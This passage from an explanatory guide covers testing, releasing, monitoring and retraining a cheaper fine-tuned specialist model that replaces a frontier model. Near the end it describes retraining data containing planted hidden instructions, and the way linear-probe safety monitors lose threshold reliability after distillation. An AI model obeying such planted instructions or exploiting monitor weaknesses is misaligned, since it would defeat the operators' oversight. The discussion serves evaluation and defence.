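If the true loss were 2.04 points, the retailer would see a loss of 1.0 point or less only about one time in twenty, so 2.04 is the upper bound on the loss. The retailer had set a *non-inferiority margin* of 2 points, the largest loss it would accept, so the specialist narrowly fails. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) uses a stricter convention that allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error, which would raise the bound to 2.24.

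The pairing makes the estimate more precise. If the retailer ignored which messages each model got right and compared only the two scores, the standard error would be 0.88 points and the bound 2.45. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free". It arises because many of the same questions are usually hard for both models.

The calculation also assumes that the messages are independent, and several messages from one customer are not. If each customer contributes *k* messages, and the differences between the models on two of those messages have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

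$$\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With ten messages per customer and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.38 and the bound rises to 2.43 points. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the usual correction also becomes unreliable when there are few groups. Two thousand messages from five large customers would therefore reveal little about the next customer, whichever formula is used. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles paired and grouped results.

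### Choosing the margin and the size of the test

The margin should depend on the cost of mistakes. In the earlier break-even example, two extra mistakes per thousand messages, a loss of 0.2 percentage points, cancelled the saving. A 2-point margin would therefore let the retailer lose ten times what it saves. If staff can correct a mistake for €0.10 instead of €1, the saving disappears at a loss of 2 points, so that is the largest margin the retailer could justify.

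Researchers often choose margins that are reasonable for research but don't show how much harm a company can accept. Brom uses 2 points because that is about the smallest difference 2,000 paired items can resolve, and advises using a smaller margin where errors have serious consequences. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) also uses 0.02, which turned out to be close to the spread between training runs of the same model. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends fixing the margin in advance and tying it to something definite, such as a service agreement.

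The margin in turn determines how many messages the test needs. For an 80 per cent chance that an acceptable specialist passes, the number is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,(p_b + p_c)}{(M - \delta)^2}$$

where *M* is the margin and δ is the specialist's true loss. With 8 per cent of messages changing between right and wrong and a 2-point margin, the retailer needs about 1,240 messages if the specialist is exactly as accurate as the original. It needs about 4,900 if the specialist is truly 1 point worse. With a margin of 0.2 points, even an equally accurate specialist needs about 124,000.

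Having more targets makes passing harder. If a specialist actually meets all five of its targets but has only an 80 per cent chance of passing the test for each, it will pass all five tests about a third of the time, assuming the results are independent. This is a reason to set few targets and to use enough test items for each.

Training data can also run short. Brom compared Laya, the small open decision model that Khan and Tiwari compressed, with Jev, a decision model available only through a provider's interface. Fine-tuning on 250 labelled examples made Laya non-inferior to Jev on some tasks, but other tasks took up to 8,000. Laya never became non-inferior on LIAR2, a fact-checking dataset, where Brom concludes that the input doesn't contain enough information. Jev's size is unpublished, so Laya may not be the smaller model.

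### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The retailer's data can't rule out a 2-point drop in accuracy, yet the retailer could also truthfully report that the specialist was "not significantly worse". If the two models were equally accurate, each of the 160 changed messages would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and 90 or more losses would occur about 7 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent limit.

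An ordinary significance test assumes that the models are equal and looks for strong evidence against this, whereas a non-inferiority test assumes that the specialist is unacceptably worse and looks for evidence that it is not. With too little data, the ordinary test finds no difference, which a careless reader may take as evidence that the specialist is as good. Suppose the retailer had used only 100 messages, and the specialist had lost 8 and gained 3. The difference would not be significant, but the 95 per cent interval would run from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 11.4.

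This mistake is common in medicine too. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference. Only 23 per cent of the 88 studies used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

A very large test can show that the specialist is clearly worse than the original and still non-inferior. If the retailer tested 20,000 messages with the same rates of loss and gain, the interval would run from 0.6 to 1.4 points, which is entirely above zero but within the 2-point margin. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes the same possibility for drugs. "Non-inferior" means only that the loss is smaller than a margin someone chose, so a report that uses the word should give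 the margin.

A narrow miss makes it tempting to widen the margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether 4-bit versions of code models were non-inferior on 542 tasks, with a margin of 3 points. Two model sizes failed with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just over the limit of 0.05, and a slightly wider margin would probably have let both pass. An honest alternative is to keep the verdict and also report the smallest margin that the data would support, as *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* does. For the retailer, that margin is 2.04 points. Readers who would accept a different margin can then judge the result for themselves.

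### Rare failures

A test in which a rare failure never occurs can still leave a worrying rate possible. If a specialist misses a share *p* of fraud messages, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the *rule of three*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the specialist catches all of 300 fraud messages, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident only that its miss rate is below about 1 per cent. If the retailer receives 1,000 fraud messages a month, the specialist could still miss nearly ten. To show a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, the specialist would have to catch about 3,000 messages without a miss. A single miss in 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the specialist would fail its target.

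The cases must also be independent. If three fraudsters wrote all 300 messages, the test would cover little more than three styles of fraud. Running the same message ten times doesn't count as ten cases either. For a failure that has never happened, a company can test invented examples, but the result applies only to similar messages and can't reliably estimate how often the failure would occur in real traffic.

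### When another model grades the answers

The sorter's answers are easy to score because each either matches the correct queue or doesn't. A specialist that writes replies is harder to evaluate, and companies often use another language model to grade them. The scoring method can affect the results more than the difference between the models does. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) used both a strict matching rule and a model grader to score 2,250 tutoring dialogues. The grader passed 949 dialogues that the rule failed and failed only 67 that the rule passed, so its success rate was 39 percentage points higher.

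In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) checked the grader by having the unmodified model answer every prompt twice and the grader score both answers out of seven. The average difference should be zero, and over 220 prompts it was −0.05, well within chance. Kaplan also included versions with known damage to confirm that the grader could detect it, and decided in advance to call two versions equivalent if they differed by no more than 0.3 points.

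By this measure, a 4-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was equivalent to the original. A 3-bit version lost 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. A company that graded only English prose would have underestimated the loss on Chinese and mathematics. With 220 prompts, the uncertainty was about 0.11 points either way, and halving it would take roughly four times as many prompts.

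Kaplan writes that the method also suits distillation, but comparing two runs of one model can't detect every bias that matters in distillation. A grader may treat two runs of the original equally and still prefer the original's long, polite replies to a specialist's short ones. To check for this bias, the retailer needs people to judge a sample of replies from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

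Those human judgements can also correct the grader's results. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use them to estimate how often the grader flags bad replies (the true positive rate, TPR) and how often it wrongly flags good ones (the false positive rate, FPR). If a share α of replies is bad, the grader should flag a share

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

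Suppose the retailer will accept at most 5 per cent bad replies, and the grader flags 80 per cent of bad replies and 4 per cent of good ones. If exactly 5 per cent of replies were bad, the grader would flag 0.04 + 0.76 × 0.05, or 7.8 per cent, of all replies. If it flags 7 per cent of the specialist's replies, the specialist seems to pass.

But the retailer knows the grader's error rates only from its human-labelled sample. With 400 labelled replies, 20 of them bad, and another 10,000 that only the grader has scored, Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the passing limit to 6.0 per cent, so the specialist fails. Having the grader score more replies would barely raise this limit, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 human labels. The retailer should also estimate the grader's error rates separately for each model. If the grader wrongly flags 4 per cent of the original's good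 replies and 7 per cent of the specialist's, the specialist will look about 3 points worse even if the two are equally good.

Relying on one grader is especially risky for safety tests. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models grade 141 replies from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for 44 per cent of the uncertainty in the average score, and their disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 17 per cent. In this test and one on political content, standard errors that ignored such differences were 53 to 70 per cent too small. Adding test items doesn't reduce this part of the error. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading prompt roughly halved the total error at nine times the cost, while a design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another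 5 per cent.

A company can rely less on graders by checking their uncertain cases. The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when its grader is unsure, then passes the case to a person if doubt remains.

### Reusing the same test

A test set loses its value when the company uses it to make choices during development. Suppose the retailer trains ten specialists that are all truly 91 per cent accurate, tests each on the same 2,000 messages and keeps the best. The standard error of each score is 0.64 points. If the ten scores varied independently, the best would be about 1 point too high on average, enough to hide the whole loss in the worked example. Specialists trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so the best score would be inflated by less than this, but it would still be too high on average.

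Choosing the confidence threshold above which a model may decide alone causes the same problem. Brom compared rules for choosing it. One rule took the lowest threshold that reached the target accuracy on the available labelled cases. It failed to keep that target reliably on new cases in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn-then-Test, the method that Saeed and colleagues used, had no such failures.

The retailer should therefore use one set of messages for tuning, choosing a specialist and setting thresholds, and keep another for a single final test. If the specialist fails and the retailer retrains it, the retailer should use new messages for the next test. The retailer also shouldn't keep adding messages to a failed test until the bound falls below the margin, because each check gives an inadequate specialist another chance to pass. Ordinary traffic is easy to replace, but fraud cases are scarcer,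 so the retailer may want to divide them among several tests at the start.

### When the test costs more than the switch saves

Careful testing may cost more than the switch saves. Wenshuo Wang concedes that the main score may be enough for a narrow, low-risk task with stable inputs, and that a short loss statement is then sufficient. For example, an internal tool that suggests tags for old photographs hardly needs to be tested on 3,000 rare cases.

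The retailer can also compare the models' accuracy with less labelling by having people label only the messages on which the models' answers differ. When both models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the message adds nothing to the difference between them. If the retailer runs 20,000 unlabelled messages through both models and the answers differ on 9 per cent, people label 1,800 messages, fewer than in the 2,000-message test above. If the specialist is again 1.0 point worse, the upper bound on its loss would be about 1.3 points, well within the 2-point margin. The labellers shouldn't know which model gave which answer. The retailer still needs a smaller random sample with full labels to estimate how accurate either model is, because this method can't find errors that both models make.

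Kübler and colleagues suggest a different way to reduce testing. They ran a model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions on which its result never changed, which were nearly half of a large test. The remaining questions contained 86 to 89 per cent of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. This works for a compressed copy of the original, but it is much less safe for a separately trained specialist, whose results also change on questions where the original's decision wasn't close.

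The remaining testing cost is part of the cost of building the specialist and belongs in the break-even calculation. At a saving of €0.002 per message, a €2,000 test adds a million messages to the break-even point. A retailer with 10 million messages a month recovers the €2,000 in a few days. One with 100,000 messages a year saves only €200 annually, which is too little to pay for building the specialist, even without a proper test.

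## Trial release, fallback and monitoring

Offline tests use saved messages, so they don't show how people and software will react to the specialist's answers once it handles live ones. A customer whose message goes to the wrong queue may send a second, angrier message, and the saved data may contain few like it. Staff who find the queues mostly right may stop checking them. If customers notice that the word "fraud" gets a faster reply, more of them will use it.

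Mistakes can also go unnoticed in live use. Gibson and Elmalaha's *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* describes a fine-tuned model with 2 billion effective parameters that screens content before publication for breaches of Airbnb's policy on pricing and payments. Airbnb reports that the model matched frontier models on 10,000 held-out examples at about one per cent of the cost. If it wrongly approves something, a guest may complain, but if it wrongly blocks something, Airbnb may never find out unless the writer objects. Monitoring only guests' complaints would therefore miss content that was wrongly blocked.

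A staged release limits the harm while the company finds out. The stopping rules in this table are invented for the retailer's sorter.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the specialist answers live messages, but the software uses only the original's answers | Unfamiliar inputs, unreadable outputs, slow replies under load | More than 11% of answers differ from the original's, or more than 1 output in 1,000 is unreadable |
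| Release to 5% of customers | Repeat messages, complaints, staff moving messages between queues | Repeat messages run 1 point above the other customers' rate, or staff find a missed fraud that could recur |
| Full release, with the original ready to take over | Rare failures, seasonal changes, slow changes in people's habits | Disagreement with the original stays above its limit for two weeks |

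### What each stage can detect

The retailer's two models gave different answers to 9 per cent of messages in the offline test. Over 10,000 live messages, chance alone would move that figure by about 0.3 points, so 11 per cent would be a clear sign that the live messages or software differ from those in the test. People should then label some of the messages where the answers differ to see which model is right.

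Shadow running can't be used to learn how people react to the specialist, because they see only the original model's replies. In a conversation, the test becomes unrealistic after the first reply, since the customer's next message responds to what the original model wrote. A specialist that issues refunds also needs simulated tools during this stage, or some customers will be refunded twice.

In the second stage, the retailer should assign customers at random to two groups and compare them over the same weeks. Comparing results before and after the switch is much weaker. For example, in AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026), an engineering leader at Revolut reports that coding time improved by about 60 per cent when the company moved to GLM 5.1, an open general-purpose model, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new model from that of anything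 else that changed at the time.

Suppose 8 per cent of customers normally write again within a week. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 9 per cent, the retailer needs roughly 5,000 customers in the specialist's group. The retailer would learn much less about fraud. If 1,000 fraud messages arrive each month, about 50 will reach the specialist, and even if it catches all 50, its true miss rate could be as high as 6 per cent. The comparison can also understate harm that spreads between the groups. If the specialist sends too many messages to billing, the billing team will respond more slowly to customers in both groups.

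To be able to return to the original model after full release, the retailer has to keep its prompt, access and software connection working, and should practise the switch. It also needs a substitute for the original in case it becomes unavailable. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* argues that businesses must assume any one model they depend on could disappear, for example after a security incident or a change of policy. Microsoft is promoting its own system for swapping models, but the risk is real for any company whose fallback model runs on another firm's servers.

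### Passing uncertain cases to the original

The retailer can also keep both models in use. In a *cascade*, the specialist answers every message first, and software passes those with low confidence to the original. Let *f* be the share passed on, and *c_S* and *c_O* the two models' costs per message. The average cost and accuracy are

$$C = c_S + f\,c_O, \qquad A = (1-f)\,a_{\text{kept}} + f\,a_{\text{passed}}$$

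where *a*_kept is the specialist's accuracy on the messages it keeps, and *a*_passed is the original's accuracy on the others. The cascade is cheaper than the original alone as long as *f* is below 1 − *c_S*/*c_O*.

Suppose the specialist costs €0.0005 per message and the original €0.0025, and the specialist passes on 20 per cent.

| | Kept messages (80%) | Passed-on messages (20%) | All messages |
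|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's accuracy (%) | 96 | 71 | 91.0 |
| Original's accuracy (%) | 95 | 80 | 92.0 |
| Cascade's accuracy (%) | 96 | 80 | 92.8 |

The cascade costs €0.001 per message, 60 per cent less than the original, and is more accurate than either model. The accuracy calculation has to use the original's accuracy on the passed-on messages, because these are usually harder than average. Using the original's overall accuracy of 92 per cent would wrongly predict 95.2 per cent for the cascade.

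Now suppose the retailer starts selling furniture, and a tenth of all messages concern it. As in the earlier example, the specialist is 95 per cent confident on these messages but right on only 60 per cent, so it answers them all itself. If the original would get 85 per cent of them right, the cascade's accuracy falls to 89.5 per cent, against 91.3 for the original alone. The share of messages passed on also drops from 20 to 18 per cent, so the system becomes cheaper to run and appears more confident although its accuracy has fallen.

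RadLE 2.0, a radiology test, found this kind of overconfidence. It gave 16 models 200 cases, let them answer "I don't know", and deducted points for confident mistakes. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the problem was especially clear in open-weight and medically trained models, which seldom declined a case and gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. A cascade would have sent few of those cases to the fallback model. Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's general-purpose model, was the best at judging when to hand a case to a person. The models differed in many ways, so the ranking doesn't show that medical training caused the overconfidence.

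Fallback has worked reasonably well in at least one live trial. *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes an eight-week pilot in a customer-service division with about 5,000 queries a day. The system combines a cascade with distillation aimed at the smaller models' weaknesses. It cut costs by 58 per cent, with 91 per cent of responses accepted, and the slowest one per cent of replies began at 387 milliseconds instead of 1,847. The acceptance rate is evidence that quality held up only if the larger model alone had a similar rate. In a separate benchmark, human evaluators judged 74.5 per cent of the routed written outputs at least as good as the frontier model's and the rest worse.

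A *router* chooses a model before either one answers, so the specialist doesn't have to run on every request. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built Switchcraft, a router for requests that call software tools. For each request, a small classifier picks the cheapest model that it predicts will be correct. This approach doesn't rely on the specialist's own confidence, but the classifier can also misjudge requests unlike its training examples.

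### Changing the prompt instead of the model

A company may be able to save money without training a specialist. *Inference-Time Distillation*, by Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, combines two existing techniques. One adds relevant solved examples to a cheap model's prompt for each request. The other samples several answers from the cheap model and switches to a more expensive model when the answers disagree. If the cheap model gave the same wrong answer each time, the answers would agree and the error would go undetected.

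*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a similar approach, tested on a banking benchmark in December 2026. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's typical failures and did no fine-tuning. The paper reports success on held-out tasks and total inference cost at three budget settings, one of which sent difficult situations to a larger model. The 7 per cent in the title is therefore evidence for tailored prompts and routing, but it is not evidence about the robustness of fine-tuned specialists. Nambiar may have a commercial interest in the method, so a company should look for an independent replication before relying on the figure.

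The costs exclude developers' time. If a frontier model costs €0.10 per task and the cheaper setup €0.007, then €10,000 of development work pays for itself after about 108,000 tasks. The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides this, but a retailer may not learn for weeks that a message went to the wrong team. Even so, it is worth including a cheap model with a well-adapted prompt in the comparison before paying for fine-tuning.

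### Monitoring for drift

After release, the retailer can watch for changes in the messages, in the specialist's confidence, and in its agreement with the original.

A team can monitor the messages by tracking their length, language and topics, and how often the specialist chooses each queue. It can also train a simple classifier to tell last week's messages from those in the test set. If the classifier does no better than guessing, it has found no difference. A change in the messages is only a warning, because the specialist may handle the new ones well.

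Confidence is the easiest signal to monitor because the software already records it. A sudden fall can reveal a faulty update or a new kind of message. But in the furniture example, average confidence would hardly fall and could even rise, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem.

Comparing the specialist's answers with the original model's on a random sample of messages would catch the problem. Suppose the retailer sends 2,500 random messages a week to both models, which costs about €6 extra. It expects the models to differ on 9 per cent of them in a normal week and sets an alarm at 10.7 per cent, three standard errors higher. If the models differ on 40 per cent of furniture messages, overall disagreement rises to 12.1 per cent, which would trigger the alarm in most weeks. The sample has to include messages on which the specialist was confident, because those that the cascade already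 passes on contain none of the specialist's confident mistakes.

Disagreement can also rise because the provider has changed the original model. The retailer can check by running the same few hundred old messages through both models each week, since only a change in a model or its software should alter those answers. Uber does something related when it chooses among models. It runs benchmarks based on real work every week and updates them, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. As in the offline test, people need to label a small random sample to find mistakes that both models make.

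### Retraining on live failures

When monitoring finds a fault, the obvious repair is to retrain the specialist on the messages it got wrong. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a small model's failures, groups them by cause and tests whether each weakness is systematic. It then builds a training set from corrected failures, similar-looking cases with different answers, and 10 to 20 per cent of the earlier training data. Fastino Labs, the authors' company, makes the system.

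Each retraining can break something that worked. Pioneer Agent therefore retrains from the base model every time, so that returning to an earlier dataset also restores the earlier behaviour. By default, it accepts a new version only if that version reaches a target score and gets no more than two previously correct cases wrong. In one run on sorting requests by purpose, the second version scored 98.5 per cent, down from 99.3, and the system went back to the first.

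Atreja and colleagues tested the system on seven sets of synthetic logs. Some examples were "poisonous", meaning they contained false premises, wrong labels or hidden instructions, and their share rose from 15 to 25 to 40 per cent over three successive batches. They compared the system with naive retraining, which used every example. Some of the naive method's corrections were wrong or missing, as they might be in a busy company. The table shows the five tests scored by accuracy or by the share of programs that worked.

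| Task and model | Pioneer Agent: first version → best version (%) | Naive retraining: first → last version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.9 → 81.2 | 71.6 → 64.7 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 27.8 → 34.8 | 19.8 → 14.5 |
| Science questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 → 78.4 | 52.9 → 55.8 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5 → 76.1 | 34.0 → 33.1 |
| Writing code, Qwen3-8B | 89.0 → 90.3 | 74.4 → 72.5 |

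The paper's summary says that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points", but that figure is the final gap between naive retraining and Pioneer Agent on trivia. Most of the gap existed before any poisonous examples arrived. Naive retraining lost only 0.9 points on trivia and improved on the science questions. The largest fall in the table is 6.9 points, on mathematics, which is still a serious loss from a routine update. Pioneer Agent's score can't fall, because the system keeps the old version whenever a new one scores worse.

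In a controlled comparison on mathematics, every method had correct answers to train on. Pioneer Agent scored 72.2 per cent and naive retraining about 64, so the choice of examples mattered even with perfect labels. Training only on clean examples scored 71.2 per cent. Pioneer Agent's lead over that method is about six answers on 572 test questions, too few to show that the more elaborate method is better than leaving out bad data.

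The limit of two newly wrong cases also needs care, because it becomes stricter as the company checks more cases. A new version that gets 1 per cent of previously correct cases wrong has a 68 per cent chance of passing a check of 200 cases, but only a 0.3 per cent chance of passing a check of 1,000.

Small losses can also add up over many updates. Pioneer Agent rechecks each new version on the previous round's evaluation set, which protects recent repairs. But if the retailer retrains monthly and each version is 0.5 points worse than the last, every version could pass a test with a 2-point non-inferiority margin against its predecessor, and the specialist would still be 6 points worse after a year. The retailer should also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the first specialist it approved.

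### Monitors that read a model's internal state

Some companies monitor a model with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal state, a vector of numbers *x*, instead of its answers. The probe computes a score *w*·*x* + *b* and flags the request as harmful if the score is above a threshold. A company that replaces the model would like to keep using the probe.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions of them that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words. AUC (also called AUROC) measures how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

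| Base model | AUC on base model | AUC on distilled model | Rotation (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5 |

The AUC hardly changed, although distillation had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 30 to 35 degrees. One reason is that a rotation of this size has little effect on the AUC. In a simple model, a probe rotated by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between the two groups. At 30 degrees that is 87 per cent, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores.

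The threshold was much less reliable than the ranking. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but alarming requests on the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90 per cent of XSTest's harmful requests, the base-model probes caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the harmful requests in the second set. A company that reuses a probe should therefore set a new threshold using its own labelled requests.

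The result covers only successors with the same architecture as the base model. If the original's internal state has 4,096 numbers at each position and a smaller specialist's has 2,048, a probe trained on the original can't compute a score for the specialist. A retailer that moves to a smaller model has to train a new probe, and one that rents the original through an API probably never had access to its internal state.

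### What regulators ask

Banks have long had to manage the risk of replacing a model. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, telling banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it, to monitor models in use, and to validate material changes. For an adjusted model, the guidance described testing the old and new versions against real outcomes before replacing the old one. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank needs to check which guidance now applies to it and whether it covers generative models.

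The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough test for whether a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. It does if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations. The company's duties as a provider, such as documentation and a summary of training data, cover only the modification.

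Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this limit. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 30 million tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷), or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is about 23,000 times less than the limit. Other duties under the EU's AI Act depend on what a system does. Software that helps to hire people or allocate work to them can count as high-risk even if it received little training, so a company with a tool like the home-care specialist would need to check those rules first.
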